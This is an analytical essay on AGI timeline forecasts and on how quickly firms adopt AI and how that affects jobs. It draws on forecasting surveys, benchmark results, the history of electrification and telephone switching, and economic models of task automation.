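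Outsiders have been more sceptical. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave a more precise version of Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. In December 2026, leading models still fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, so the earlier of Amodei's two years looks wrong. The later year is still possible, and the AI Futures Project's November forecast makes it much more plausible than it seemed in the summer.

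Private predictions by company staff are better evidence than public ones because they do less to help raise money. In April, the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to some company researchers it respects who were predicting, both privately and publicly, that AI research would be automated even sooner. It noted that many other researchers disagreed.

Company leaders' claims are hard to discount entirely because they affect other forecasts, so a survey of experts is not a fully independent check on what companies say. The biggest influence on Mayland's Millennium Prize forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland gave a 40% chance of success by 2030, against about 20% for the median expert, and suspected that some of the other experts had not seen the remark.

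### Predictions that were too early

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years". That deadline passed in 1985. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that far ahead can't be tested soon, and people had been making them for decades.

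These failures are a good reason to distrust a confident date. They are weaker evidence that today's dates are too early, because until AGI arrives, the only predictions that can be shown to be wrong are those that were too early. If AGI arrives in 2030, the many people who expected it in 2060 will have been wrong by three decades, but their error can't be counted yet. For now, only forecasts of smaller milestones can reveal predictions that were too late.

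### Recent forecasts that were too cautious

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on risks to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

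The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. General caution about technology therefore can't alone explain why they underestimated AI. Carbon capture requires companies to build and pay for large plants, whereas a new model can raise a benchmark score on the day it is released. Someone who underestimates what AI can do may still overestimate how quickly businesses will adopt it.

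LEAP's short-range forecasts have often been too low as well. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and one reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three. The forecast was still clearly too low, but by less than the five-year gap suggests.

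The spring 2026 survey produced a similar result. Members predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The longest measured when the survey began was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth expected for the year had already happened with more than seven months left.

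By November, METR's newer results reportedly involved tasks that take a person about a working week. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. If a working week is the new 50% horizon and the ratio is still about five, the 80% horizon is now around eight hours. The median expert had expected that level in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. METR has changed its tasks since the spring, so the comparison is rough.

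The largest surprise was in mathematics. In LEAP's first surveys, only 23% of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September on the revised Tier 4, the hardest part of the collection. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI introduced that tier in July 2025.

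The panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In November 2026, a little over a year later, AI helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The forecasting question remains formally open because it requires the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, to accept a solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. For the one problem solved before, the wait was seven years.

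This rule makes the panel's forecast look somewhat better, because a proof would have to appear in print by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. If the experts understood the rule and spread their 20% evenly over the time available, they gave a proof as early as November 2026 very roughly a one-in-ten chance. A single surprise of that size would prove little, but several in the same direction suggest that the panel expects progress to be slower than it is.

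The wording of the question matters here too. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that people and AI produced together could satisfy LEAP's question without resolving this one. The median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

### Does accuracy on benchmarks help to date AGI?

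Not every group has been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, for example, the forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too high on one software engineering test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

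They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

The evidence so far gives little support for adopting the AGI dates of the most accurate forecasters. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, although that analysis did not cover AGI dates.

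People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of his disagreement with Lifland is about how closely benchmarks track progress toward AGI, which a year of benchmark results cannot settle.

Simple methods also did well in the 2022 tournament. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, and the median of all their forecasts did no better. This gives some support to trend extrapolation over expert judgement, at least for a few years ahead. But many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur, which suit simple rules.

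### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. It contains enough dated numbers for others to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. At a steady 75% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

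The authors graded their own work, and in August they dropped some older predictions from the calculation, so the new figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%. They also acknowledged clear misses. Public concern about AI grew much less than they had predicted, and China does not seem to have merged its leading AI projects into one. The most doubtful step is using an average pace to predict a date. In the scenario, progress accelerates sharply once AI does most of the research, so progress at 75% of the predicted pace before that point is little evidence about what happens afterward.

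Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the group behind the scenario was never confident AGI would arrive in 2027, though many newspapers treated that year as a firm prediction. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the writing began, and changing the year in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario is therefore roughly what the group expected.

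Their medians for AGI have moved a long way:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2028, with a 23% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, according to readers who quoted the forecast in comments on the AI Futures Project's post. In November the group raised its estimate of that chance to between 35% and 65%. Some of the early forecasts were for slightly different milestones, but the size of the changes is clear.

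Forecasters should revise their dates when evidence arrives, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next month should move it today. Lifland's median fell steadily from 2060 to 2031 over four years, and the Metaculus median fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five. These long runs in one direction suggest that forecasters updated too slowly on the evidence. Since early 2025 the dates have moved in both directions, which is more consistent with good forecasting.

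AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous models, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 then implied a speedup that was very unlikely under the group's August model. The group's correction to this assumption had moved the forecast in the wrong direction. The August model was more careful than the one behind *AI 2027*, but the extra care had not made this assumption more accurate.

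### How wide the range should be

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) argues that nobody should hold a narrow forecast, because well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow range would require great confidence that the others are mistaken. It also argues from the fact that experts known for specific dates have broad distributions themselves. When Kokotajlo's median was 2030, his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead.

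Averaging Kokotajlo's forecast with the LEAP experts', at equal weight, gives a similar answer. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026 gave a 28% chance of TED-AI by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. By 2039, the LEAP panel's probability is 20% and Kokotajlo's is at least 76%. These average to about 48%, so the median falls around 2040. The combined probability reaches 10% during 2028, and the panel's 20% for "after 2100 or never" becomes 10% in the average. The 80% interval therefore runs from 2028 to at least 2100.

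LEAP's experts have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, which is a reason to give their forecast less than equal weight. With three-quarters of the weight on Kokotajlo's forecast, the median moves to about 2033. Even then, the mixture gives no more than a 78% chance of AGI by 2050, so the 80% interval still extends beyond that year. Combining the forecasts can also hide the fact that they define AGI differently.

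News in 2026 has moved the near end of the range closer but barely changed the far end. If the AI Futures Project's November estimate replaces Kokotajlo's earlier one in the equal mixture, the 10% point moves from 2028 into 2027. The far end stays the same because it depends on the LEAP experts, who last gave dates for AGI in the spring and may well give earlier ones when the institute next asks. The Metaculus median was February 2033 in early September, about the same as it had been in February.

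Forecasters who share their evidence have not come to agree either. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was about five years away and Lifland's about nine. By April, the figures were roughly three and seven. When a reader raised the persistent gap in August, Lifland conceded that it was somewhat concerning. The two men work together, use the same model and see nearly all the same data, so more data of the same kind may not bring other forecasters into agreement.

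## Why firms adopt a capable technology slowly

Even if forecasters agreed on a date for AGI, they would still have to estimate how long firms would take to replace staff with it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first working version to ordinary use, has often taken decades. Managers' caution explains some of that time, but a firm can also have good financial reasons not to buy a machine that works.

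### When AI is worth using

Suppose an employee does a task at a cost of h. A firm that tries AI first pays c to run the system and k for someone to check the result. With probability p the result passes the check. If it fails, the employee does the task after all. Some errors also get past the check. If AI raises the chance of such an error by q, and the error costs L, the firm saves money only when

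c + k + qL < p × h.

*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) cites tests in which Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 and took 45 minutes per task. If a task costs $50 of an employee's time and $12.50 to check, the model must succeed at least 78% of the time to be worth using at that price, ignoring undetected errors. A weaker model that costs $2 per task needs to succeed only 29% of the time, so it may well be the better buy. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

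Epoch AI has found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, but the cost of checking the AI's work doesn't fall with it. In this example, even a free model would have to succeed at least a quarter of the time to be worth using, because the firm would still pay $12.50 to check each attempt.

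Liability adds to L. If an undetected error in a contract costs $100,000, and using AI raises the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost is $100. That is twice what the employee costs, so AI is more expensive whatever its success rate. A firm also can't easily pass the blame to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for wrong advice about fares that its website chatbot had given a customer. Regulation can also keep k high, for instance where the law requires a qualified person to sign off the work.

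Trust matters because the firm doesn't know p or q when it starts. A sensible manager checks everything at first and checks less only after a long run of good results, so checking costs are highest at the beginning. When a new model replaces the old one, part of that record no longer applies.

Whole jobs are harder for AI than single tasks because errors accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job only 36% of the time, assuming errors are independent and nobody fixes them. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move* describes a test of office tasks in which a model passes a task only if it succeeds in all five attempts. Claude Fable 5 passed 57.8% of the tasks, the best result among 28 models. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has some interest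 in finding weaknesses, but requiring repeated success is close to what an employer would want.

### Tests of AI on real work

None of the six models in Epoch AI's November 2026 tests met the standard it expects of its staff. They came closest on analysing a data centre, where Hong found that two Claude models did as well as a contractor. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the marking criteria on average, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index misses something that matters at work.

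Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round as 11 tasks ranging from graphics to short research articles. Models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model included so much information that the result was hard to read. A human designer produced a simple chart. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier criteria first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is two-thirds of the way to automation.

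The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours per project. The projects include architecture, video animation and data analysis. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each AI result with one from a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

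The best rate was 2.5% when the index first appeared. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that by July 2026 the rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Fable 5. The top score had doubled about every three months. The latest models are stronger than Fable 5, so the top rate in December is probably higher than 16.1%.

Even so, a client who gave every project to Fable 5 would have had to reject about five out of six. The average project was worth $600, so at a 16.1% success rate, trying the AI first saves money only if running it and checking its work costs less than about $97 per project. That limit is slightly too low, because a freelancer may be able to use parts of a failed attempt.

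In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that AI could take over a profession.

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark in which models must work through thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files from projects lasting several weeks. Fable 5, the top-ranked model, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

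Researchers call this pattern of abilities jagged because a system can be far better than people at one task and worse than a competent beginner at another that looks similar. Benchmarks show some of this unevenness. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra scores a record 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch index but 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The contrast between mathematics and office work is much sharper. Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems but mistook a fault in its own experiment for a discovery.

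The jaggedness of AI's abilities makes it harder to manage as well as less useful. An employer can assume that a new employee who solves research-level mathematics will notice when a fifth of the data is missing, but cannot assume this of an AI system with the same mathematical ability. The firm has to test the system on each task separately, and the results may change with the next model.

### Factories and electric motors

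Firms also have to redesign their work around a new technology, which can take longer than any other step. The best-known example is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David used in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to David's study as cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

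A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, owners therefore stacked the work on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. The first factories to electrify often just replaced the engine with a large motor and gained very little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* describes how factories could then be light, single-storey buildings, with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them.

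Few owners would pull down a serviceable building to get these benefits, and many waited until they needed a new plant anyway. According to David's figures, electricity drove only slightly more than half of factory machinery by the early 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, about four decades after the first power stations opened.

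### Telephone operators

Telephone companies took almost 90 years to mechanise one task, connecting calls, which operators originally did by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and an automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. According to the Richmond Fed's *Goodbye, operator* (2019), only around 300,000 subscribers had automatic service in 1910. AT&T, which dominated the American industry, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978.

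Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used AT&T's archives to study why the company was slow to replace telephone operators with mechanical switching. For nearly three decades, the machines were not good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s saved little money, and mechanical switching did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917. The delay before then was a lag in capability, so slow adoption should be measured from that date.

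By then AT&T had strong reasons to automate. An area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, and each new subscriber made the operators' work more complicated. The company's engineers expected machines to cut the number of operators needed by 70–80%.

But besides connecting calls, operators timed them for billing, looked up numbers, handled emergencies and helped callers in difficulty. AT&T had to find other ways of doing all this. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, teach customers to dial, win over the managers of its regional companies and get regulators to approve new prices. Callers had always asked for an exchange by name, which was impossible on a dial with only numbers, so engineers put letters next to the numbers. Even after AT&T had solved these problems in general, each exchange needed two to three years of preparation.

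Cost explains most of the remaining delay. Mechanical switching saved the most money in large cities, where manual switching was most complicated, and much less in small towns. Many smaller places had to wait until the equipment improved or the local market grew. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) tracked what happened to the operators. After years of preparation, the changeover took a few minutes. In the cities they studied, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50–80%. They used family trees to trace women who had changed their names on marriage. They then compared operators in cities that had switched with operators in cities that had not, and with similar women in other jobs. Ten years later, the operators whose cities had switched were less likely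 to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older women were especially likely to have left the workforce.

Women who reached working age after the changeover fared better and were as likely to have jobs as earlier cohorts had been, because secretarial and restaurant work grew. Many of the secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The losses were harder to offset in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

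National totals hid the local job losses. Census figures imply that the telephone industry had about 140,000 operators in 1920 and nearly 190,000 in 1930. The number rose because the network was growing so fast, even though almost a third of AT&T's telephones were on dial service by 1930. Someone who looked only at the national count that year would have concluded that automation was not eliminating operators' jobs.

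Some automation happens faster. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that hybrid seed corn spread quickly where it suited local conditions, since farmers could plant it without changing much else. Washing machines replaced hand laundering in a similar way. They argue that a task is harder to automate the more it interacts with other tasks. The basic charts that Epoch now partly automates fit this pattern, since making them depends on little else.

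### How far adoption has gone

Surveys of firms count any use of AI, however small. The US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025. The bureau later widened the question to include any business function, and about 18% said yes at the end of 2025. Individuals have adopted AI faster. More than a billion people now use it, and Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled.

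Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 sorted samples of Claude's use by whether the user handed over a whole task or worked on it with the model. Businesses that had built Claude into their own software handed over whole tasks in 77% of their use, compared with about half in Anthropic's chat application. These are shares of AI use, not of all the work a firm does. A firm that sends Claude one invoice a week and never looks at the result would count as delegating everything, even if people did all its other work.

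### Decades or years

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions can change, and they expect it to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

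Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the number of users is a good measure of how much they use a technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and AI agents that can work alone for hours have appeared since, but a technology can still have many users without doing much of their work.

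Firms may adopt AI faster than they adopted electric motors or mechanical telephone switches. They can subscribe to an AI service without scrapping a building, so the main cause of delay in David's account doesn't apply. Software is also economical in small towns, where mechanical switches weren't. Employees often know how to use AI before their employer buys it, whereas AT&T had to teach the public to dial.

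AI may also be able to do some of the installation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can install and test software, fill in online forms and update customer records. The model operates programs designed for people, so a firm can start using it without rebuilding its systems. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

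An AI agent that can install itself would remove only some of the obstacles that held AT&T back. It could rewrite the billing software and draft the new instructions, but regulators would still have to approve the prices and managers would still have to accept the risk. An agent that scores 72.6% would also make many mistakes that someone would have to find. The telephone case is therefore a better guide to AI than electrification is, at least for work closely tied to the rest of a firm's work. Work that stands alone and is easy to check could shift to AI much faster.

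Adoption may also remain concentrated in a few industries for some time. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the best models earn a high return, such as chip design and finance. The best model scored only 12% on their test, which covers those sectors, when they published it in early November. If they are right, AI companies could grow enormously while most employers change little.

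The number of users cannot settle the dispute, since both sides accept that it is large. The growth of fully delegated work, measured as a share of all working hours, would be much more informative. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve. If the curve is logistic, growth is almost exponential at first, and the time it takes to get from 10% to 90% of the final level is

ln 81 / ln 2 ≈ 6.3

times the early doubling time. If fully delegated work doubles every year, the main part of the transition will take a little over six years. If it doubles every four years, it will take 25.

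The same curve gives rough estimates of how long adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90%. AT&T's figures for 1930 and 1940 imply about 38 years, partly because of the Depression. The Census Bureau's figures for 2023 to 2025 imply about eight years for AI, if every firm eventually adopts it. But that is the time for firms to start using AI at all, and replacing staff with it could take much longer.

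The timing of growth in delegation would also help show why firms adopt AI slowly. If weak models are the main obstacle, firms should delegate noticeably more work within months of each major release. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the main obstacle is how slowly organisations change, delegation should rise at a fairly steady rate whatever the AI companies release, and hospitals and banks should lag well behind software firms even when the same model does their work equally well.

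New companies offer another test, because they have no old routines to redesign. If firms that rely on AI from the start take a large share of their markets within a few years, diffusion could be fast even if established employers hardly change. If these firms stay small, or hire staff at the usual rate as they grow, that would support the view that diffusion will be slower.

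## When automation removes jobs and when it adds them

A firm that adopts AI may end up with fewer staff or more. To work out which, economists usually divide production into tasks and ask who or what does each one. *Tasks at Work* (2026) points out that assembly can be done by craft workers, less skilled workers, people using computerised equipment, or robots.

### The task framework

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the standard account. When a machine takes over a task, people lose that work (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of the product or have money left for other things, and firms need more people for the tasks machines can't do (the productivity effect). Over time, firms also create new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines (the reinstatement effect).

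The productivity effect is small when a machine is barely cheaper than a person. Suppose a clerk costs $20 an hour and software that does the same work costs $19. The firm replaces the clerk but saves only $1 an hour, which does little to raise demand elsewhere. If the software cost $2, the firm would still replace the clerk, but it would save 18 times as much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call barely cheaper machines "so-so" technologies, and these can be worse for workers than much better ones.

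Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that automation cut American demand for labour by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks restored almost all of it. Over the next 30 years, automation cut demand by about 0.7% a year and new tasks restored only half of that. They inferred these figures from labour's share of income in each industry, so some of the later decline they attribute to automation may have other causes, such as employers' growing power to hold down pay.

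Economists often accuse people who fear automation of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. If it did, every hour of work done by a machine would leave one hour less for people. The amount of work isn't fixed, because the productivity and reinstatement effects can add to it. But people will do the additional work only if there are still tasks that they do better or more cheaply than machines.

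### New kinds of work

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2024) has the best evidence on reinstatement. It compares successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles to find when each kind of work first appeared. Later editions added titles such as airplane designer and conference planner. About 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. New titles tended to appear where inventions increased what workers could produce, not where inventions replaced them. Since about 1980, new work has been concentrated in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Before then, it included many middle-income factory and office jobs.

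A 60% share after 78 years means that, at a steady rate, only about 1.2% of jobs turned into new kinds of work each year. In the faster of Levy Yeyati's two simulated transitions, AI displaced nearly 9% of the workforce a year at the peak. New work need not match that pace, because many displaced people would move into existing kinds of work, but at the historical rate it would absorb only a small share of them.

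A more basic doubt is whether new tasks will go to people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that new jobs only recombine simple mental operations that people have always performed. Writing instructions for a chatbot was a new job in 2023, but it combines deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines can do all the simple operations, they can do any new job made from them, perhaps from the day it appears, and the reinstatement effect would then create work for machines.

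### How much more customers buy

For a single industry, the balance between lost and added jobs depends largely on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose each worker produces g times as much as before and the price falls in step, to 1/g of its old level. The price elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Customers then buy g^e times as much, and each unit needs 1/g as much labour, so the labour needed changes by a factor of

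g^e × 1/g = g^(e − 1).

| Elasticity of demand | Jobs if productivity doubles | Jobs if productivity rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −68% |
| 1.0 | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | +41% | +216% |

Whether jobs grow or shrink depends only on whether e is above or below 1. Better technology makes the change larger in either case.

The formula also assumes that firms pass all their savings on to customers. If competition is weak, doubling productivity might lower the price by only 29% instead of 50%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the industry would then lose 16% of its jobs instead of adding 41%.

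James Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) uses two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars to show that the elasticity of demand falls as an industry matures. During the nineteenth century, machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, so one weaver could produce as much as 50 had before. The number of weavers still rose, which means output must have grown more than fiftyfold. Cloth had been so expensive that most people owned few clothes, and they bought much more each time the price fell. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had most of the cloth they wanted. Productivity kept rising, but sales no longer kept up, so employment fell. Employment in the steel and car industries later rose and fell in the same way.

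Employment growth in an automating industry is therefore weak evidence that the growth will continue. If the elasticity of demand for cloth fell from 1.5 to 0.5, the same doubling of productivity that once added 41% to the workforce would later cut it by 29%. For AI, forecasters also have to guess how customers will respond to prices that have never existed, such as how much legal advice people would buy at a tenth of today's price.

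Employment can grow at firms that adopt AI while it falls across their industry. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, cites a study in which employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI. Some of that growth may have come at the expense of rivals, because a firm that cuts its prices can take their customers. Demand for one firm's product is therefore more elastic than demand for the whole industry's.

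### Jobs with a bottleneck

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* identifies another factor besides demand, the number of tasks in a job. A single machine may be able to do everything in a job with few tasks, while a job with many may still need a person for one of them. On this view, people should worry more than they do about trucking and warehousing.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyses jobs in which poor work on one task lowers the value of the rest. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of all the tasks, multiplied together, give the value of the output, and workers divide a fixed amount of time among the tasks that haven't been automated.

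Suppose a job consists of research and drafting, and a worker spends 20 hours a week on each. Output is the quality of the research multiplied by the quality of the drafting, and both start at 1, so output is 1. A machine then takes over the research at a quality of 0.8. The worker can now spend all 40 hours on drafting and, if quality rises in proportion to time, drafts at a quality of 2. Output rises to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A firm that compared the machine with the worker on research alone would have rejected it, but using it raises output by 60%. Drafting also becomes harder to automate, because a machine would have to draft twice as well as the worker originally did to match the new output, although the firm might accept somewhat worse work to save the wage.

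Partial automation can therefore raise workers' pay. For the same reason, an occupation's exposure score, which estimates how much of its work AI could do or assist with, is a poor predictor of job loss. Exposure scores usually average over tasks, and Gans and Goldfarb show that such averages overstate displacement when the tasks depend on one another.

Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* examines Dario Amodei's remark in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. If people spend all their time on that remaining tenth, each can produce ten times as much, so everyone keeps a job only if customers buy ten times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, the demand formula implies that 68% of the jobs disappear. Gans's example of a lawyer suggests that workers might instead use the time they save to improve their service. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents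 can spend that time understanding the client's aims and testing a strategy, so the number of cases per lawyer rises by much less than tenfold.

The remaining tenth also has to be worth something. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) analyses automation by its effect on the value of expertise. Their earlier study, *Expertise* (2025), found that when machines take over a job's simpler tasks, wages tend to rise and employment to fall, because the remaining work requires more skill and fewer people can do it. Automating the most expert tasks tends to lower wages and raise employment because more people qualify for what is left, so workers can keep their jobs and still lose much of their income.

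Firms may also automate a bottleneck step before machines can do it better than people. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, some of which AI can run one after another without human involvement. If AI already does the steps before and after a given step, a firm may let AI do that step too, even if a person would do it better, because this avoids handing the work over and back. A small improvement in AI's performance on that one step can then lead the firm to automate the whole sequence.

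Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the bottleneck idea to the whole economy and call the bottlenecks weak links. They combine the outputs of all tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, using an elasticity of substitution below 1, which means that a large amount of one task cannot make up for too little of another. If that elasticity is 0.5 and the tasks have equal weight, total output Y follows

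1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + …

If machines reduced all but one of the terms on the right to zero, total output still could not exceed the output of the one remaining task, and people who do that task would be extremely valuable.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller version of this model to American data since 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. The results are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines took over in each year, a method Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic".

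*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these weak links. People who expect AGI within a few years expect most of the links to disappear. The historical data cannot show whether that will happen, because people were needed for many tasks throughout the period. If machines can do every task, no human task is left to gain value, so the argument that workers are protected when 90% of tasks are automated no longer applies.

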